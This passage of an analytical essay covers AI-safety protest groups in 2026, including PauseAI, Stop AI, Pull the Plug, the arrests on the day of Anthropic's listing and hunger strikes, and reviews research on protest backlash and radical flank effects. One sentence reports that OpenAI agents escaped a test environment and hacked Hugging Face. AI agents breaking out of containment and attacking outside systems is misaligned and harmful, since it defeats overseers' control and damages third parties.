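| Amodei | Outside evaluators, coordination on pace, international cooperation | Not necessarily |
| Stop the AI Race | A promise from each lab to pause if the others do | Once every major lab agreed |
| Campaigners against RSI | A global ban on AI systems that build other AI systems | Only for that kind of development |
| PauseAI | A treaty that halts frontier training | Yes, until developers could show it was safe |
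| Stop AI | A permanent ban on artificial general intelligence | Yes, for good |

Amodei and Trazzi both want companies to act together, so an executive who accepts Amodei's second step has less reason to call Trazzi's demand absurd. Trazzi's demand was also milder than PauseAI's, but he led the marchers in chanting expletives about Altman and Amodei, which was ruder than anything in the video that Marcus Abramovitch had complained about in 2024.

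Supporters of the activists also disagree about the remedy. Hastings-Woodhouse's interview with Shapira has chapters titled "Build the Speed Dial, Not the Pause Button" and "Was Calling for a Pause in 2023 a Mistake?", and another promoting PauseAI UK's November march.

### Which way the influence ran

Activists had been demanding a halt for three years before Amodei wrote his essay, but there is no good evidence that they changed his mind. Company staff had their own, more immediate reasons to worry. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

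There is much better evidence of influence in the other direction, from insiders to activists. The Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted a newspaper report with PauseAI's weekly figures. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, then jumped to 681, almost 14 times the rate before the summer, in the week of Coxon's warning. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which may explain some of the increase, but it had held protests for years without a similar rise in sign-ups.

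*Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything.*, a post on the forum page of PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, likewise said that events since Coxon's resignation had greatly widened the Overton window. It urged readers to spend the following few days contacting journalists and policymakers, preferably through existing organisations, and attending protests.

Much as Johannes Ackva had argued, an insider's warning made people want something to do, and PauseAI had events to offer. When Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, handed out flyers outside Brixton tube station in London, strangers came up to him every few minutes. They talked about schoolchildren losing the ability to think and sloppy work at the office, and those who mentioned "killing everyone" were mostly young. The public was not recoiling from the group, though sign-ups and friendly passers-by don't show what legislators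 think.

### Pull the Plug and PauseAI's own request for restraint

Pull the Plug, the British group that disrupted the hotel dinner, gained recruits the same summer. Frieda Lurken, who helped start Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, founded it at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Its main demand is for citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI, which is less drastic than a ban and leaves open what the citizens would choose.

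Four members planned the dinner protest in a bar below Waterloo Bridge. Two unfurled a banner and shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia" while Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before, filmed them. Staff or guests wrestled the protesters out of the door, and the group posted an edited clip on Instagram. Emma wanted to show people that they could confront executives and "make them feel uncomfortable". A month earlier, another member had climbed on a chair at a London conference and given a speech that drew 153,000 likes on Instagram and coverage in the Washington Post. Interrupting a conference for a few minutes can evidently reach far more people than handing out flyers for an afternoon, though likes are a poor measure of how many people it persuaded.

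PauseAI and Pull the Plug had organised the February march in London together. By the autumn, Fournes was calling direct action "extremely counterproductive". Formosa Deportiva quotes him predicting "an immune response" from society and a "golden opportunity" for AI companies to describe the whole movement as criminals. *Some key events described in the Atlantic article* reproduces a passage in which he had told The Atlantic that PauseAI's protesters stand in one place and perhaps deliver a message, but don't stop people going to work or block the streets.

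Policy insiders had used much the same argument against PauseAI. Fournes' version is stronger in one way, because a roadblock gives the people stuck behind it a personal grievance, whereas people can walk past a picket quickly. It is also untested. Pull the Plug's actions have so far inconvenienced diners and conference guests rather than commuters, although the joint march in February briefly stopped traffic on a major London road.

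Pull the Plug's funding may be a bigger liability than its banners. Its organisers say an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry supports it. A journalist who suspects astroturfing cannot check the donor's other interests without knowing who the donor is.

### Arrests on the day of Anthropic's listing

KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* describes two rallies outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. Former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers joined the first, which called for an end to recursive self-improvement (RSI). Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over its direction and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, told the crowd that companies planned to automate the whole process of developing AI. Stop AI's rally began at noon, and some of its members sat down in front of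 the entrance. Police arrested four of them at the request of the building's owner and issued citations.

More than 100 people demonstrated during the day, but most had left before the arrests, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). One of the four people arrested was Guido Reichstadter, whom Stop AI claimed in April to have removed from the group.

Coxon, Kokotajlo and Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, joined the protest against RSI. Coxon said it didn't matter whether people invested in Anthropic, and that the company should lobby governments and work with its rivals for a complete ban. David Krueger, the researcher who had supported Stop AI's defendant, questioned how much the demonstrations would influence Anthropic's employees, some of whom he thought had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

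Krueger questioned whether protest would work on that audience, not whether the blockade would embarrass anyone. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, also quoted that day, warned that shareholders might push Anthropic to move faster. Neither man asked for restraint in his published remarks.

The coverage shows how easily outsiders merge separate groups. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* says the demonstrations "escalated" when Stop AI blocked the entrance, as though the former researchers' rally had turned into a blockade. In New York, police arrested at least four other people who tried to block the front door of Nasdaq's building in Times Square. Wilkins's *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (2026) explains that these protesters objected to workers' pensions being exposed to AI shares and to the military's use of Anthropic's models.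 Yet the summary of KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) says protests in both cities were "over AI risk".

A reader who skimmed these reports could easily conclude that police had arrested eight people for warning about runaway AI, and that Kokotajlo, who has testified before Congress, was involved. Insiders fear this kind of association. Holding the rallies at different times of day did not prevent it, though holding them on different streets might have worked better.

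### The hunger strikes

Four days after the listing, Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates about a hunger strike outside the same building. Reichstadter had held a hunger strike there in September 2025, when he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard and lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Trazzi started his own strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter, and The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported that three men were fasting by mid-month. Business Insider and The Verge covered the strikes, but UnHerd reports that neither AI company responded.

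A hunger strike is legal and doesn't obstruct anyone, so most objections to direct action don't apply, but safety people raised different ones. When somebody posted about Reichstadter's strike on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that it would achieve next to nothing, that Reichstadter was harming himself, and that attention would encourage others to copy him, and reported the post to the moderators. Another reader thought effective altruists were far too quick to decide that such tactics were useless. In response to the London strike, a commenter begged anyone planning to risk their life to think for more than five minutes about how it would help, and then not to do it.

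The fear that others would imitate the hunger strikers was well founded. Reichstadter's example inspired Trazzi, and a second protester had joined Callender by his third day. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reported for Gizmodo that several more people skipped the Thanksgiving meal in solidarity. This worry is about the strikers' health, so it would remain even if every legislator admired them.

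Callender was trying to use Anthropic's reputation against it. He said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for 40 days or more, and he planned to move on to OpenAI afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. This works only if the public blames Anthropic, rather than Callender, for his suffering. Anthropic also has a reason to hold out, because giving in to one striker would invite others.

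TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and would end his strike if Anthropic met any one of them. He wanted the company to stop RSI and all training, and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He also made the more modest demand that it warn its users that AI might kill everyone, though Anthropic had already told its investors nearly as much.

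One visible result of the 2025 hunger strikes was publicity for Trazzi, who first became known through his own strike and went on to lead marches of nearly 200 people in March 2026 and about 400 in July. He might have become an organiser without fasting, but the publicity is unlikely to have hurt his recruiting much.

### From the demand to the tactics

Callender's request for a warning label shows how far the argument had shifted. The label would let customers read what shareholders have already read, and few people could call that extreme. A young man refusing food to get it does look extreme, so an insider who objected to Callender in November 2026 would most naturally have objected to the fast.

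The insiders' calls for a slowdown have not made every demand respectable, however. Amodei did not ask for a halt, and that September his company's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, published a piece titled "You can't do safety from second place", which is a reason not to stop alone. President Trump wanted AI companies to "self-police", even though several of them had asked for rules. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that Trazzi complained at a march on 17 September that the government had rebuffed industry leaders' requests for regulation. A Republican staffer who takes her lead from the White House may consider even pacing too much, and a pause more so. Good behaviour by protesters will not help an analyst persuade her to support a treaty.

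With legislators who take Amodei seriously, the reputational worry is now mostly about activists' tactics, but it is unclear whether the worry has grown or shrunk. Insiders have more to lose now, because a blockade can embarrass the cause just as these legislators have started to listen. But these legislators have also heard about the danger from chief executives, company researchers and the news, so a protest by four people sitting in a doorway is a much smaller part of what they know about it. For legislators who have paid no attention to any of this, the old worry about first impressions still applies.

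## What research on protest says about backlash and moderate allies

Fournes called direct action counterproductive. Psychologists have tested that claim on other movements, studying whether disruptive protest lowers support for the protesters and how it affects moderate groups on the same side. Policy insiders have more reason to care about the effect on moderate groups, because they run the equivalent groups in AI safety.

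### How extreme protest affects its own cause

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reported six experiments, three of which were preregistered (the researchers recorded their plans in advance). The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020). In an earlier version of the research, described in Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same*, participants recruited online read an article or watched a video about either a moderate or an extreme protest. They then rated how extreme the protest was and how much they identified with the movement and supported it.

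In all six experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma*, people supported a movement less when its protesters behaved more extremely. In five, they also supported its central cause less. Their own politics made little difference. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of protesters who stopped carloads of Donald Trump's supporters from reaching a campaign event. Feinberg said that extreme protests against Trump even made people more willing to support him.

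The last three experiments suggested that the backlash occurred because observers thought the extreme behaviour was immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters, and so identified less with the movement. Marcus Abramovitch instead complained that PauseAI's stunts looked juvenile. A silly stunt that harms nobody may not provoke moral disapproval, so these experiments are weak evidence about how people would react to one.

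The researchers also surveyed 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and their answers suggested they expected it to increase public support. This is a reason to discount an organiser's confidence that a blockade will win people over.

### Does a lawful march count as extreme?

Feinberg and colleagues define extreme protest as behaviour that people perceive as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. Breaking the law is not part of the definition. A picket that leaves the pavement clear would normally count as moderate, while Stop AI's padlocking of a door would count as extreme. Pull the Plug's protest at a hotel dinner, which lasted a few minutes, could count as either. A hunger strike mainly harms the striker, so it doesn't fit the definition well.

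Legal protests can still count as extreme. Drivers held up by the London march of February 2026 may have found it highly disruptive. Dolan also lists inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme behaviour, along with blocking traffic and vandalism, so a lawful rally that chants expletives about Sam Altman may lose some of the benefit of being lawful.

These results are a good argument against escalating from a picket to a blockade. They are much less useful for deciding whether to hold a picket at all, since comparing a moderate protest with an extreme one doesn't show how either compares with no protest.

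James Ozden, in a critique reposted as *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the experiments give both kinds of protest the same audience. Outside the laboratory, a radical act usually gets far more coverage, so it might win more supporters overall even if it persuades a smaller share of the people who see it. If a picket reaches 10,000 people and wins over 2% of them, it gains 200 supporters. A blockade that reaches a million people and wins over 0.5% gains 5,000. But if the blockade instead puts off 0.5% of its audience, it loses 5,000, and the extra coverage makes the loss larger. Ozden's argument therefore holds only if extreme protest wins over more viewers than it puts off, and Feinberg's result about Trump suggests that it can reduce support.

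Stanford's account suggests that a new movement could use extreme tactics to get noticed and then switch to moderate ones. Stop AI's blockades drew little attention until a court jailed someone for one of them.

### How radicals can make moderates look reasonable

A radical group could hurt or help its moderate allies. People might transfer their dislike of the radicals to the moderates, which psychologists call assimilation. Or they might compare the two groups and find the moderates more reasonable than they otherwise would have, which is called a contrast effect.

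Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments, one about animal rights (1,116 participants) and one about climate change (1,656). Each participant read about a moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone, and a second group whose tactics and demands the researchers varied. In the animal rights experiment, the second group's radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing streets with animals' blood. In the climate experiment, its radical activists damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. When the second group's tactics were moderate, it held peaceful marches and teach-ins.

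People liked the unchanged group better when the other group used radical tactics. The table gives their average ratings of the unchanged group.

| Rating of the moderate group | Other group's tactics moderate | Other group's tactics radical | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: identification (7-point scale) | 4.09 | 4.44 | 0.19 |
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
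| Climate: identification (100-point scale) | 53.78 | 59.02 | 0.17 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.31 | 73.15 | 0.14 |
| Climate: willingness to act (100-point scale) | 48.88 | 53.13 | 0.13 |

These effects are small. If one person who had read about the radical tactics and one who hadn't were picked at random, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations means the first would support the moderate group more only about 54% of the time. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics cut support for the radicals' own group from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

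Participants also rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical when they could compare them with a violent group's, as the contrast explanation predicts. The researchers measured these impressions rather than controlling them, so they can't be sure that the impressions caused the extra support.

The results on demands matter more to PauseAI, because it makes a sweeping demand by lawful means. Some participants read about a group that wanted to end all use of animal products, or all use of fossil fuels within a year. Such demands sharply reduced support for the group making them (from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights experiment), but had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. That should reassure insiders who fear that talk of a pause will hurt their own reputations. It is disappointing for PauseAI US, which hopes its demand will make milder measures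 easier to pass. However, the participants were members of the public, and legislators considering a bill might react differently.

### Whether the cause itself suffers

Simpson and colleagues found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause, including climate policies. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more recent studies with similar results. Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain to read about climate protesters who either held placards at a peaceful rally or blockaded and spray-painted property. Nylund says extreme tactics can alienate people from the activists, but that he found no evidence of harm to the wider movement or climate action.

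This is hard to reconcile with the five experiments in which the cause lost support. One possible explanation is that many people have already made up their minds about climate change. According to Stanford's account, an extreme protest is unlikely to change opinions about a cause that people have long debated. This can't be the full explanation, because animal rights is also an old cause, and the working paper *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements* found that extreme tactics reduced support for it. But if settled opinions do protect a cause somewhat, AI safety is less protected than the climate movement, because many people are still forming their first opinion of it.

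### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Social Change Lab looked for a contrast effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent five days blocking the M25 motorway around London by climbing the gantries above it. The polling company YouGov questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again in the following fortnight. It asked about Just Stop Oil, the more moderate Friends of the Earth, and climate policy.

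The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support rose more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased more. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth and 0.14 points more identification with it, both statistically significant.

Just Stop Oil probably caused only part of the overall rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each point was associated with a 0.09-point increase in support. Even if that link is causal, it accounts for only about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or about a third. COP27, a United Nations climate summit, was in the news at the same time and may explain much of the rest.

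The summit could also explain some of the link, because people who started following climate news more closely would hear more about both groups. Social Change Lab answers that if general interest in the climate were responsible, one might expect greater awareness of Just Stop Oil to go with greater support for climate policies, and it did not. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out every such explanation.

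The policy questions covered measures such as ending new oil and gas licences, according to *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*. Support for these measures rose between the surveys, but slightly less among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, a difference small enough to be due to chance. There were also hints of polarisation. As they heard more about the protests, people who already identified with Friends of the Earth seemed to become keener on climate policy, and others less keen. This pattern was not statistically significant in the before-and-after comparison.

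The target of a protest may also matter. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* used three surveys of about 2,000 people each around the group's protests that spring, and found no drop in support. Social Change Lab speculates that blocking oil depots annoyed the public less than blocking a motorway. If that's right, a sit-in at OpenAI's door, which mostly inconveniences the company, gives Fournes less reason to worry than a roadblock does.

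### Telling the groups apart

A moderate group can benefit from contrast with a radical one only if people know that the two are separate. Simpson and colleagues made this easy by giving each group its own name and description, and they checked that participants had understood what they read. Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which the researchers think favours contrast. If more time passed, as it would for a legislator who read about a blockade in November and heard from a think tank in February, people might be more likely to let their opinion of the radicals colour their opinion of the moderates.

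Even in the climate experiment, there was slight assimilation: some dislike of the radicals apparently carried over to the moderate group, though other effects outweighed it. Radical tactics made participants think that other people supported the moderates, and participants who thought so tended to support the moderates themselves. After the researchers controlled for this, the remaining effect of the radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative.

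Other experiments have had mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used invented newspaper articles about a British campaign for sustainable university catering (485 participants) and an American campaign against fracking (455 participants). A radical group increased support for moderates in the British study. In the American study, it only reduced support for the radicals, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted most strongly to the tactics. Insiders sympathise with AI safety, so their dismay at a blockade may be a poor guide to how strangers will react.

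Moderates may be able to strengthen the contrast with radicals by speaking up. *They're going too far*, a preprint about a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, concludes that moderate climate activists gain public support when they actively distance themselves from radicals. This supports PauseAI US's decision to separate itself publicly from Stop AI, but it also gives policy institutes a reason to distance themselves from PauseAI.

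Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, and possibly turn into harm, if critics persuade the public that the radicals and moderates are one group. To make that case, critics of AI safety could point to the similar names of PauseAI and Stop AI, or to the shared funding that worried Leicht.

AI groups are also much less well known than Just Stop Oil, which 87% of the people in Social Change Lab's survey said they had heard of before the motorway protests. Probably few voters have heard of any AI policy institute, and they can't see one as reasonable by comparison with protesters if they don't know it exists. A legislator who has already met someone from the institute is better placed to distinguish it from the protesters blocking a door.

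### Protests against genetically modified crops

Experiments usually measure reactions to one protest, whereas a historical case can show what happened over several years. *Go Mobilize* examines how European activists helped bring about a de facto moratorium on new genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s. Its author had taken part in AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours on the history, and surveyed six expert historians.

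In the mid-1980s the public was largely unaware of GM technology. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. During those years mad cow disease frightened people about food, scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, and the press became more hostile. Activists pressed supermarkets to remove GM ingredients, and several national governments banned crops that the EU had approved. By June 1999 five countries were refusing to approve any new GM crops.

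*Go Mobilize* found no GM protest of that period with tens of thousands of people, and some of the protests were undignified. Activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, a leading GM company, and others protested naked at a United Nations food summit. Activists also destroyed crops in test fields, often secretly, and the number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The radicals kept their ties with mainstream environmental groups throughout, so undignified and illegal tactics evidently did not ruin the campaign.

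It is much harder to say how much of the movement's success the protests caused. Mad cow disease would have made people wary of new foods anyway, and the activists had sympathetic politicians, such as the Greens, in several governments. *Go Mobilize* considers the lack of such allies the main obstacle to an AI pause. It also cites a survey in which 67% of experts on protest thought a sympathetic government was at least quite important to a movement's success.

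A reader objected that the campaign against GM crops had won the wrong policy, since nearly everyone with technical knowledge thinks Europe overregulated them. The author agreed that there is a scientific consensus that GM crops are safe. The case is therefore an awkward precedent for people who want to keep experts' respect, because the activists got their moratorium while most scientists thought they were mistaken.

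In the comments on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a companion study, another critic argued that earlier campaigns had never faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that policymakers considered so important to national competitiveness. In 2023, *Go Mobilize* judged that the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s was probably as strong as the AI lobby, and estimated that biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003. The pro-AI network Leading the Future alone has since reported raising more than half that sum, which makes the comparison less encouraging for activists.

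### What polls can say about warnings of extinction

*Go Mobilize* also cites an experiment by the Existential Risk Observatory, in which people who saw media coverage of AI extinction risk became more supportive of a pause. This counts against the idea that the message is too strange for the public. But people can accept a warning and still think badly of the protesters who deliver it.

Poll results also depend on wording. In April 2023, 69% of Americans told YouGov that they supported a six-month pause in "some kinds of AI development". Support was 61% when YouGov repeated the question that July, and 51% when another organisation, Rethink Priorities, worded it differently. PauseAI's figure of 64% to 69% is therefore near the top of the range, and a six-month pause in some kinds of development is much milder than PauseAI's treaty. These polls predate the alarming news of 2026, which may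 have changed people's answers.

Agreement also doesn't show that people care enough to act. In one survey that *Go Mobilize* cites, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. But the same was true of Medicare and Social Security, which voters clearly care about.

### Legislators, funders and laboratory staff

None of these studies measured whether a legislator or official stopped meeting a moderate group because of another group's protest. Most of them measured public opinion, which matters to insiders only indirectly. Simpson and colleagues argue that protesters often win public support first and that this support then influences politics, but an adviser can lose a minister's trust without any change in the polls.

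Averages can also hide the reaction insiders fear most. Suppose a blockade makes 95 of 100 legislators slightly friendlier to a think tank, but the other five, including the chair of an important committee, stop returning its calls. A survey might still record a small gain. The hints of polarisation around Just Stop Oil make this worry realistic, since the people who seemed to become less supportive of climate policy were already sceptical. But Simpson and colleagues found that the benefit to moderates did not depend on whether participants were Republicans or Democrats.

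Donations involve real money, so they are closer than survey answers to what insiders could lose. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied gifts to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a publication sympathetic to protest. Social Change Lab says he found that white donors gave more to moderate groups such as the NAACP as radical groups became prominent, and that there was no white backlash in funding. Haines counted Martin Luther King's organisation among the more radical groups. Historical data can't easily show what caused the increase, though. Moderates may already have been gaining support, and radicals may have escalated to be noticed.

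Staff at AI labs differ even more from the people in these studies, because they are the target of the protest. The GM case doesn't help much either because, as *Go Mobilize* points out, the activists had no allies inside Monsanto to lose. Its author was unsure whether AI safety's allies inside the companies justified a gentler approach, and thought the question needed more research.

Researchers could test the effect on access more directly. Simpson and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Wouters and Walgrave on how protest persuades political representatives, so legislators can be studied. A policy group could request a meeting with all 535 members of Congress, mention a recent AI protest in a randomly chosen half of the requests, and count how many offices agreed. If about half would normally say yes, the experiment could reliably detect a fall of about 12 percentage points, but would probably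 miss a smaller one. The group would also draw the attention of more than 260 offices to the protest, and some of them might otherwise never have connected it with the group.
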